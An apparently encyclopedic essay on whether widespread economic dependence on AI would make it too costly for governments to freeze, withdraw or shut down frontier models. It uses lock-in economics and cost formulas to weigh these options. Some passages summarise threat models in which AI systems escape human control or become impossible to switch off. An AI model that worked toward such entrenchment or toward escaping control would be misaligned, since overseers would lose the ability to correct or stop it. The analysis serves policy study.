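# Economic dependence on AI and the cost of restricting frontier models

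## The claim that adopting AI now makes it too costly to restrict later

Economic dependence on artificial intelligence is the reliance of firms, public services and households on AI systems that they could give up only at a loss. This is mostly an ordinary business matter, like reliance on electricity or payroll software. It matters for AI governance because governments may someday want to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for fear of cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape human control. If much of the economy depends on those models by then, restricting them will cost more than it would today. Some researchers expect the cost to be so high that no government would try.

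*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies publicly called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI. The worry about dependence is that ordinary adoption, through many individually sensible purchases, makes any such capacity too expensive to use.

Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Firms and public bodies adopt AI widely, because it does existing work more cheaply or does work they could not do before.
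2. They reorganise around it. The staff who used to do the work leave or move to other jobs, software and procedures change, and new contracts assume that the AI will be there.
3. Losing it becomes expensive, because the old way of working has gone and rebuilding it takes time and money.
4. Governments see the expense and leave the models alone, even when they also see a danger in them.

Economists describe the middle of this chain using the terms "switching cost" and "lock-in". A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one supplier or technology to another, including retraining, rebuilding and recertification. Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology costs so much that users keep it even when they would not choose it if they were starting over.

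None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. A firm may use AI every day but keep its old procedure running, so that losing the AI is only a nuisance. Or it may have reorganised completely and still lose little, because another company sells a model that does the same job. Whether high costs would stop a government from acting is a political question that cost calculations alone cannot settle, because a government that took the danger seriously enough could accept very large costs.

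### Who makes the argument

Barnett (2026) makes the most direct recent version of this claim in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, one of which is "societal dependence and public support". He argues that the most visible costs of restraint grow as the economy, the military and daily life absorb more AI. Investors add to these costs by putting large sums into data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. The public may also come to like AI for benefits such as medical breakthroughs, relief from dangerous work, or companionship.

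Barnett expects the risks of continued development to outweigh the immediate costs of stopping, even if the economy depended on AI. But politicians would find those costs hard to defend, because they would be obvious and immediate, while the harm that stopping was meant to prevent would not yet have happened.

Barnett grades each pathway as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. He grades dependence as difficult to reverse, the political influence of AI companies as reversible, and both continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. In his map of how the pathways interact, dependence does not directly cause any of the others, but it worsens the effects of several. One of these is company influence, which also worsens the effects of dependence. The grades are his own judgement, and he offers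 no measurements to support them.

Other writers describe a much more drastic outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "self-reinforcing dependence", in which AI-managed operations speed up commerce until firms need still more AI just to keep pace. This process ends in "irreversible entanglement", when nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, much as nobody can switch off a power grid without immense cost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents a similar scenario. Automation makes life better at first, so people do not resist. Countries try to agree on limits, but any country that cheats would gain a decisive economic advantage. By the time the pattern is clear, automated systems run electricity, water treatment, food distribution and manufacturing, and turning them off would immediately collapse the economy.

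Barnett cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) for the idea that dependence will spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a wider risk than the cost of a restriction. In the milder of its economic scenarios, people stay wealthy or grow wealthier while their share in economic decisions shrinks, and the apparent prosperity may hide the shift. If that is right, the usual warning signs, such as falling incomes, would not appear in time to prompt anyone to act.

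Barnett's version requires only that restricting AI becomes more costly and that policymakers are reluctant to accept that cost, while the power-grid comparison requires an economy that cannot function at all without AI. Evidence could therefore support Barnett's version without supporting the stronger one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, observed that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harms to justify control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

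Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Seventy years later the pollution was well known, but change had become hard. Collingridge called this growing difficulty entrenchment and traced it to interdependence, in which other technologies develop around the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) connects entrenchment with what economists call lock-in.

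They also point to a less familiar idea of his, the "hedging circle". Electricity planners assume that demand will grow, because that seems the safer assumption, and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand does grow, which makes the forecast look correct and justifies more building. Barnett's remark about data centres would describe a similar process if cheap and abundant computing leads firms to become reliant on it, as investors were betting they would.

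Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone has to decide how much to spend on it. A sensible answer depends on how severe the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. Croy points out that if ignorance were total, one might as well choose a path at random. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and hindsight, where people can make rough forecasts and improve them.

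This objection matters for AI because advocates of early restriction rely heavily on ignorance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should not wait to pause, because the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will become dangerous and the pause has to come before anyone trains such a system. Barnett likewise says that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Croy would ask what justifies giving something up now to protect against a harm of unknown size. Barnett in effect replies that governments can give up little at first. He recommends preparations such as tracking AI chips, which he expects to cost relatively little, and leaves the decision to halt development for later. That is a reasonable answer for chip tracking, but it would be weaker for a rule that held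 back adoption itself, since firms would start losing the benefits straight away.

### Three levels of dependence, four kinds of restriction

Much of the disagreement comes from using "dependence" to mean different things. Provider dependence means relying on one company's model, which a rival's model could replace. Technology dependence means relying on AI, whichever company supplies it. Frontier dependence means relying on the newest capabilities, which older or weaker models lack. A firm can have any of these without the others. For example, a translation agency that has laid off its translators may be unable to work without AI but need only a two-year-old model.

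"Restriction" also covers several policies. The mildest for existing users is a freeze, which stops the training or release of more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. Barnett proposes a freeze that bans training above a set amount of computing power but still permits inference, the running of models already trained. Governments can also set conditions on release, such as safety tests that a developer must pass before selling a new model. A withdrawal takes away a model people already use. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The most severe restriction is a shutdown of all inference. Barnett mentions it as a last resort if states do not trust the monitoring of each other's chips. They would then power off the chips and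 let inspectors from rival states check.

Suppose a bank's system reads loan applicants' payslips, passports and company papers and flags anything that does not match. The system runs on one developer's newest model. The bank has closed the department that used to check the documents by hand.

| Restriction | What happens at the bank | Dependence that decides the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on more capable models | The system runs tomorrow as it did today; the bank forgoes later improvements | Frontier dependence, and only on models that do not exist yet |
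| Conditions on release | A planned upgrade arrives late, or with some functions missing | Frontier dependence for the length of the delay; provider dependence if rivals' upgrades arrive on time |
| Withdrawal of the deployed model | The bank must move to another model and test the system again | Provider dependence if a rival's model is as good; frontier dependence if only weaker ones remain |
| General shutdown of inference | Document checking stops until the bank hires and trains people | Technology dependence |

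The bank's worst loss, the closed department, would matter only in a general shutdown, not in a freeze. The most alarming accounts of dependence, those about the power grid and the collapsing economy, also describe a general shutdown, but the treaty proposal and Barnett's own plan aim to stop new training. The cost of a shutdown does not by itself show that a freeze is impossible.

Barnett's paper suggests one way to restore the missing step in the argument. A freeze is enough only while the existing models are safe to leave running. Once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, restrictions have to cover inference too, which is harder to enforce. He notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of only a few. Deleting the model is not a sure remedy either, because no state can prove to another that it has destroyed every copy. On this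 view, delay gives dependence longer to grow and leaves the government needing a kind of restriction that is harder on people who depend on AI.

### The case that dependence is overstated

Sceptics can accept that adoption will be very wide and still reject the conclusion. They would say that most work only has to be done well enough. A model that reads payslips accurately gains little from also being able to do research mathematics, so the bank depends only slightly on frontier capability, even though it bought the newest model. It may have bought that model only because it was the one on sale. If the government withdrew it, the bank could switch to a rival's model, an older general model, a narrow model built for document checking or, more slowly, people. Each substitute limits the loss, since no firm need lose more than the cost of switching to the next best option plus any resulting difference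 in quality.

Wide adoption does not necessarily remove those options. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list human dependence as one reason an off switch for AI might not be enough. They also argue that delegating work to AI is not by itself a permanent loss of control, because people may keep decision rights, replacements and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

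A related political objection is that the argument from dependence assumes support for AI will grow but opposition will not. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios in general, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for containing feedback that reinforces the trend but none that resists it. He accepts that sunk costs and organisational routines produce lock-in, and he can imagine workers, suppliers and AI companies forming a bloc to defend the system they depend on. But he finds it equally plausible that people who lose jobs or autonomy to AI would organise in opposition. Barnett concedes part of this, noting that job losses and misuse could offset public support.

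*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that a technology can become easier to control over time, the reverse of Collingridge's view. It accepts that interests gather around a technology and resist control. But as an activity grows, its harms become harder to dismiss, engineers learn how to reduce them, and advocates of control who lost the early rounds start to win, so regulation arrives late and then catches up. The article says this pattern works only where the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. Those who want frontier AI restricted early generally believe that it does not meet this condition.

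Finally, obstacles other than dependence may be what stops governments from imposing a freeze. To enforce one, they would have to find the chips, persuade rival states to accept inspection, and prevent better algorithms from making dangerous training possible on small computers. Barnett lists these as separate obstacles and rates some as harder to reverse than dependence. Governments would also need the legal power to order a freeze. Perez points out that Congress has created no general federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that the executive order on frontier AI of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. If a government cannot lawfully order a freeze or verify one, lowering its economic cost would not make it possible.

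This last objection is strong, though it assumes that the obstacles are independent. Legislators may decline to create a power to halt AI because they already expect that using that power would hurt firms in their districts. The missing law would then look like a legal obstacle even though economic dependence was the reason for it.

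## How firms come to depend on AI

Firms usually come to depend on AI through a series of separate decisions, each cheap or profitable at the time. The bank that closed its document-checking department would first have connected a model to its records, then adjusted its procedures to suit the model, and only later decided it could do without the staff. The bank could fairly easily reverse the early decisions, which tie it only to one supplier, but the later ones tie it to AI in general and might take years to undo.

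### From use to dependence

An employee who uses a model in a chat window can stop at any time. Leaving gets harder once programmers have connected the model to the customer database, the document store and the software that records decisions. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) lists proprietary interfaces, supplier-specific data structures and complementary tools among the things that make switching expensive, and notes that research on cloud computing found similar causes. To switch, programmers have to rewrite the connections for another model. This work is tedious but ordinary, and there is less of it if the firm put a layer of its own software between the model and its other systems.

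Staff then learn which instructions the model follows reliably and keep using them. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, suggest measuring lock-in by looking at fine-tuned models, supplier-specific tools and the portability of prompts. A prompt that works well on one model may produce errors on another, so a firm that switches models has to test and rewrite its prompts. It can reuse its fine-tuning examples if it kept them.

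AI systems used in regulated work also need approval. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. For some classes the provider may do the assessment itself, while systems built into regulated products may need an outside assessor. Replacing the model inside an approved system can mean repeating much of the testing and paperwork, even if the new model is better. Spending more money will not always speed this up, because outside assessors have queues. The Pentagon faced similar rework when it set out to replace Anthropic's Claude.

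A firm whose connections, prompts and approvals are built around one supplier's model can rebuild them around a rival's, but switching suppliers does not restore the staff it has cut. CNA's *Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI* lists the insurer Allianz, which reportedly planned to cut up to 1,800 travel insurance jobs as AI replaced manual processes, and the software company WiseTech, which announced about 2,000 cuts, nearly a third of its workforce. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

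That count leaves out people firms would otherwise have hired. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) describes how some companies leave vacancies open or hire fewer graduates instead of laying anyone off. Stanford researchers, cited in UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*, likewise attribute the employment gap among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI mainly to reduced hiring.

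A hiring freeze may prove harder to reverse than a layoff. A firm can try, for a while, to rehire people it dismissed, but if it stopped taking graduates five years ago, it has no former employees to bring back. Its senior staff can still do the work, so nothing looks wrong until they retire, and the firm then has to wait while it trains their replacements. It is easy to overstate how far this has gone, though. *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (People Matters, 2026) describes an OECD survey in which 11% of employers adopting AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and only a fraction of those called AI a major reason. Employers using AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting them.

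Even if a firm keeps its staff, they may no longer be able to do the work without AI. There is little evidence on this. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four consecutive working days. Their results cover ten people, of whom six were university students and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day, when they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

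Participants' work took longer than they expected. Some put tasks off until the four days were over, and some accepted lower quality, such as an email to a professor in imperfect English. Some asked other people for help, though they had come to see this as a burden on others, and two found it more useful than the model. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. All ten said that using language models had impeded their skills. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". One undergraduate would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

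Her case is worse for an employer than that of someone whose coding skills are rusty. That person can practise, but she would have to learn from the beginning, and she doubted that she had the will to. The study cannot show how common such cases are, because Oh and colleagues chose people who already relied heavily on language models and did not test their skills or measure their output. They interpret the disruption as a sign that people had rearranged their work around instant help, and explicitly not as a sign that their skills had degraded. The withdrawal also lasted only four days, so people could postpone difficult tasks and had little time to relearn skills. The results are therefore weak evidence about a withdrawal lasting a year.

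### When a user will switch

A buyer changes suppliers only if the gain from doing so, discounted to today's value, exceeds the switching cost. If a rival product is better by an amount *g* each year for *T* years, the buyer discounts future money at a rate *r*, and the switch costs *S*, the condition is:

g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)ᵀ > S

Suppose a rival AI supplier would check a bank's documents as well as its current supplier does for $100,000 less a year, but switching would cost $300,000. At a discount rate of 10%, five years of savings are worth about $379,000 today, so the bank should switch. If it expects to replace the system again in two years, the savings are worth only about $174,000, so it should keep its current supplier. Switching costs also helped to keep companies on mainframe computers after cheaper machines appeared.

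Rapid progress in AI gives firms a reason not to switch suppliers, because better models appear every few months and no supplier's advantage lasts long. But if a firm expects to change models often, it has good reason to build its systems so that switching is easy.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes a pattern of bargains followed by "ripoffs", in which sellers who know that buyers will become locked in offer low prices to win them, then charge more once switching is hard. Competition for new customers can in principle compensate buyers in advance for the later high prices, though Farrell and Klemperer think it usually does so imperfectly. They also warn that lock-in is "seldom absolute", since almost any buyer will switch for a large enough gain.

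The rule applies when a firm can choose whether to switch, and a government restriction removes that choice. If the government withdraws the bank's model, the bank has to pay the $300,000 even if the move doesn't make sense, and it may end up with a worse system. Switching costs can be high without anyone noticing, because firms don't pay them until they switch.

### How early adopters tip a market

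Network effects arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. They come from other people's purchases, unlike switching costs, which come from a buyer's own past purchases. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro developed the idea of network effects in the 1980s. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of a railway, which gains from using a particular gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

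Direct network effects seem weak for AI models, because a bank gains little when another bank buys the same one. Indirect effects are more plausible. A popular model attracts consultants, compatible software and job applicants who already know how to use it, all of which make it more useful to later buyers.

W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how a few early buyers can decide a whole market when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology worth more to them at that moment, given their own taste and the number of earlier adopters. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* restates the model so that it is easy to try with small numbers.

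Take two AI suppliers, A and B. Half of all firms, type R, value A's product at 10 and B's at 5. The other half, type S, value A's at 5 and B's at 10. Each earlier customer adds 2 to the value of a supplier's product. Suppose the first six firms arrive in this order:

| Arrival | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Firm buys | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
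| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |

The sixth firm prefers B's product on its merits but buys A's, because A has four customers and B has one. An S firm buys from A once A's lead exceeds (10 − 5)/2, or 2.5 customers, so with A ahead by three, every later firm will buy from A too. Before anyone has bought, each supplier has an even chance of winning. If the first two firms to arrive are both type R, A's chance rises to five in six.

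The worse product can win. If S firms valued B's product at 10.9, it would be worth more than A's on average, but a lead of three would still tip the market to A. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse such an outcome, and that buyers who anticipate what others will choose can make it worse. The result depends on increasing returns. If earlier customers added nothing to a product's value, the market would settle near an even split.

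When a market tips towards one supplier, firms come to depend on that provider. The argument about restriction depends on a different competition, between doing work with AI and doing it by hand. Each firm that moves to AI could make manual work less practical for the rest, as training courses close, agencies stop supplying clerks and customers come to expect answers within minutes. A late adopter with good reasons to keep its staff might then switch to AI anyway, like the sixth firm. This is a plausible use of Arthur's model, but his mathematics does not establish that AI adoption works this way, so the claim is a conjecture.

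### The QWERTY dispute

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck like this, and their usual example is the typewriter keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the QWERTY layout became standard through early accidents and survived because typists had learned it and employers bought the machines typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it typed enough faster to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

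Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. The Navy study had weak controls, and Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days just to regain their old speed, and QWERTY typists given extra practice then improved faster than they did. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any employer with a typing pool could have profited from it, with a discounted gain many times the switching cost. Employers did not retrain their typists, which suggests that the gain was small.

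In later work they separated three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier events:

- In the first degree, history decides the outcome but nobody is worse off for it, as when a country settles on driving on the left.
- In the second degree, people regret the outcome once they know more, but they chose sensibly given what they knew.
- In the third degree, the outcome is inferior and people could have avoided it, because a better and achievable option was known at the time.

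Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. They doubt that the third is common, because whoever owns a better technology can profit by persuading people to adopt it.

The claim that AI will become expensive to restrict requires only the first degree, because AI may be the best choice for every firm that adopts it and still be costly to remove. Barnett's larger worry, that governments may discover the danger after the economy has reorganised, is an example of the second degree. Leaving the models alone could then be the right decision, given the cost of removing them. Only the argument for holding back adoption now requires the third degree, since it assumes that governments can already identify a better path.

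The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis therefore applies mostly to early restriction. Even there, it relies on someone profiting from the better option, and nobody earns much by protecting strangers from cyberattacks. So firms' choice of frontier AI shows that it suits them, but it is weak evidence about the risk to everyone else.

### Weaker oversight and AI-written software

Burnat and Davidson (2026) apply these ideas to AI by modeling a vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worthwhile only if evidence of harm gives the customer some recourse, such as compensation or a believable threat to leave. A switching cost *s* reduces that recourse from δ to δ/(1 + *s*), so the customer keeps half of it at *s* = 1 and a tenth at *s* = 9. With less recourse, the customer monitors less. The vendor is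 then less likely to be penalized, so it spends less on prevention while still meeting the documentation requirements.

In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 0.37 when *s* is 9 and to 0.27 when *s* is 1. They chose these numbers for illustration, and their single-vendor model leaves out competition. They also find that strong enough independent audits would solve the problem at any level of lock-in. Even so, the mechanism makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because governments may learn less about the harms if dependent customers stop looking for them.

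In a chapter on firms that use AI to write software, Schieferdecker distinguishes "software production lock-in" from tying a firm's systems to a platform or its infrastructure to a provider. In software production lock-in, the way a firm makes software depends on a particular AI model or platform, and its development knowledge, tests and automated procedures are all built around that tool. The chapter makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how many firms are in this position.

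The conditions for firms to become dependent on AI seem to be spreading. In McKinsey's annual survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Such a firm no longer relies on an outside company to maintain that software, but it may rely on the coding agent.

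If a firm lost the coding agent it used to build software, the finished software would keep running, and the firm's main difficulty would be repairing and changing it. Coding agents could also rewrite the connections that tie a firm to one supplier's model, which would make it easier to switch suppliers. Firms would therefore probably depend less on any one supplier but more on AI in general.

### What adoption figures can and cannot show

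Estimates of business use of AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of US businesses used AI in early May 2026, with rates of 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. By December the Census-based figure had reached 25%, according to the IBTimes UK report on Goldman's layoff count. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* finds that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. In McKinsey's survey, 89% of respondents said their organisation used AI regularly in at least one business function.

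The surveys differ in their respondents and their wording. The Census Bureau samples employers of every size, most of them small, and asks about the previous two weeks. Gallup asks employees, who may use AI without any decision by the firm. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) puts adoption at around 9% in mid-2025 on that basis. The question now covers any business function, so some of the increase since then comes from the new wording.

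Measures closer to dependence give much lower numbers. The Census figure for staff cuts comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Use | Closer to dependence |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | 19.8% of firms used AI in the past two weeks | 2% of firms had AI-related staff cuts |
| Gallup | 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year | 16% used it daily; 14% of those in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done |
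| McKinsey | 89% of organisations used AI regularly | 14% of those using AI reported that it had helped to shrink their workforce |

Bonney and colleagues also found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% used it only to help workers with tasks, not to take any over. Similarly, in a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

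Dependence is probably concentrated in a minority of firms that have adopted AI much more deeply. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 6% of respondents credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and with significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links AI use across more business functions to staff cuts in the Census data. It finds no such link for use by individual workers after controlling for use across functions.

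These surveys do not record what a firm would do if it suddenly lost its AI model, whether its old procedure still works, how long a replacement would take, or whether a two-year-old model would be good enough. They count a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements the same as one that uses it only to approve loans. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI where their firm has not formally adopted it, so some managers may not know how losing it would affect their own firm.

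A firm can depend on AI even if AI has added little to its profit. Only 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said that AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, but that figure compares AI with the old way of working. A bank that replaces its document-checking department with an AI system may save almost nothing, yet with the department gone, it could not check documents if it lost the system.

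## Calculating what a restriction would cost

Profit is a poor guide to what a restriction would cost, because a firm can depend on AI without profiting much from it. A better measure is how much firms would still produce if they lost some or all of their AI. Economists can't observe that in advance, so they estimate it, usually starting from how much firms spend on AI.

### The first-order rule

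In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that gives a simple estimate for small restrictions. If an input becomes slightly scarcer, the economy's output falls by roughly the input's share of total cost times the percentage cut in the input. This is because firms keep buying an input until the last dollar they spend on it brings in only a dollar, so a firm that loses the last unit loses about what it paid for it.

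Suppose AI makes up 2% of costs across the economy and a restriction takes away 30% of it. This could mean that firms use 30% less AI, or that they use as much as before but the models are 30% less useful to them. Multiplying 2% by 30% gives a loss of 0.6% of output. Economists usually measure the cut in logarithms, which treat it as a series of many small cuts and give a loss of 0.02 × ln(1/0.7), or about 0.7% of output.

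The 2% figure is somewhat higher than current evidence supports. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked US executives in March 2026 about their firms' AI budgets and estimated total spending of roughly $280 billion for the year. That is a little under 1% of US output, and it includes hardware, staff training and IT support as well as the models.

Spending also excludes the value people get without paying for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the value to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. A restriction could eliminate some of that value without changing measured output much.

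### Why the rule fails for large cuts

Hulten's rule is exact only for very small changes. It treats every input with a 2% share alike, whether electricity or office furniture. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) cites oil as a reason to doubt the rule, since sharp rises in its price came before almost every US recession and seem to have mattered far more than the size of the industry would suggest.

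The rule goes wrong because firms give up the least valuable uses first. A bank short of AI would stop using it to summarise newsletters before it stopped using it to check passports. The deeper the cut, the more each lost unit is worth, and how quickly that value rises depends on whether the bank has anything else to use. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another in production, and a value near zero means it hardly can.

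Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to large changes by bringing in these elasticities, along with the links between industries. Their full model covers a whole network of producers, but a single equation, the constant-elasticity production function, is enough to show the main effect:

Y = [(1 − s) + s × A^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

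Here Y is output as a fraction of its earlier level, *s* is AI's original share of costs, A is the fraction of AI that remains, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else. The amount of everything else stays fixed.

With an elasticity of 0.5, *k* is 1, and output is 1/(0.98 + 0.02/0.7), or 0.9915, a loss of just under 0.9%. With an elasticity of 0.1, *k* is 9, and 0.7^(−9) is about 24.8. Output is then (0.98 + 0.02 × 24.8)^(−1/9), or 0.958, a loss of 4.2%, which is six times the first-order estimate for the same spending and cut.

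The size of the cut matters as much as the elasticity:

| Share of AI lost | Loss of output, first-order rule | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 38% |

The simple rule is good enough for a 5% cut, even if AI is very hard to replace, but it is useless for a 60% cut unless one already knows that AI is easy to replace.

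In the 4.2% case, AI's share of costs rises from 2% to about a third, valued at what firms would now pay as they compete for the AI that is left. Oil's share also rose in the 1970s, though less sharply. NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* shows spending on oil rising from about 2% of the economy in 1970 to about 7.5% around 1979–80. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated damage of the 1970s oil shocks to world output. Economists used the same kind of formula in 2022 to estimate what a cut-off of Russian gas would cost Germany.

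This gives "dependence" a more exact meaning. Surveys of adoption and spending help estimate *s*. When the bank closes its document-checking department, it lowers σ, but *s* stays the same if it spends no more on AI. An economy could therefore become much more dependent on AI without any change in the figures that statisticians collect.

If the elasticity is below one, the formula implies that output falls to zero when AI use does. That can't be right, because hardly any firm used AI in 2021, and the economy produced nearly as much then as it does now. Firms would find some way to work without AI, at a higher cost, so the elasticity can't stay constant as AI use approaches zero. The formula is therefore little help in estimating the cost of a general shutdown of inference beyond the first few weeks.

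### Why notice lowers the cost

Immediately after a withdrawal, the bank can do almost nothing to replace the model, so its elasticity is close to zero. Within a month or two, it can connect and test another model. Within a year, it can hire and train people to check documents, and redesign its loan applications so that there is less to check. These substitutes weren't available at first, so the elasticity rises with time. Paul Samuelson called the general result the Le Chatelier principle, after a principle in chemistry. It states that a buyer responds more to a change once it can also adjust its other inputs.

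Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 for the first six months after AI falls by 30%, and 0.5 after that. The economy loses output at a rate of 4.2% for half a year and just under 0.9% for the other half, which comes to about 2.5% of a year's output. If the government instead announces the withdrawal six months ahead and firms use the time to prepare, the elasticity is 0.5 from the start and the first-year loss is just under 0.9%. The notice saves about 1.7% of a year's output, minus whatever firms spend on preparing.

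These elasticities are illustrative, and the real ones for AI could be higher or lower. The saving also depends on firms believing the announcement, because a bank that expects the government to back down won't hire anyone. The formula also leaves out any harm from keeping the model in use for another six months, which may be too long if the government is withdrawing it because criminals are using it to attack hospitals.

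### A freeze and a withdrawal compared

The cost of a freeze is the improvement that firms would have had from newer models.

Suppose new models would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, and a government freezes development for two years. Output falls gradually behind where it would have been, by 1% at the end of the first year and 2% at the end of the second. The gap averages 1% over the two years, so the loss during the freeze is about 2% of one year's output.

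The total depends more on what happens afterwards. If developers quickly release models as good as those they would have had without the restriction, the gap closes and the total stays near 2%. If the gap closes steadily over two years, the total is 4%. If growth merely returns to its old rate, the economy stays 2% below its former path every year, which adds another 20% over the following ten years.

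The table compares this with a two-year withdrawal of 30% of AI, using the elasticities above and assuming that firms get their models back after the two years. All figures are percentages of one year's output.

| Restriction | AI is 2% of costs | AI is 4% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal without notice | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Withdrawal with six months' notice | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Freeze, immediate catch-up | 2% | 2% |
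| Freeze, no catch-up within ten years | 22% | 22% |

Doubling AI's share of costs nearly doubles the cost of the withdrawal but doesn't change the cost of the freeze, provided that new models would still have added one point a year. The argument that adoption will make AI too expensive to restrict therefore applies much more strongly to a withdrawal than to a freeze.

A freeze without catch-up still has by far the highest cost in the table, even though nobody would lose anything they already had. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues similarly in a paper on state and local AI laws that the long-run cost of a rule is the products and inventions that never appear. This is a fair objection to a rule that permanently discourages invention, but a two-year freeze would mostly delay it. Chip makers and data-centre builders could keep working during the freeze,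 as could researchers if it covered only large training runs, and their work would do a good deal to help developers catch up afterwards. A freeze that also banned research would leave developers less to build on. Even full catch-up wouldn't help anyone who died waiting for a drug that came two years late.

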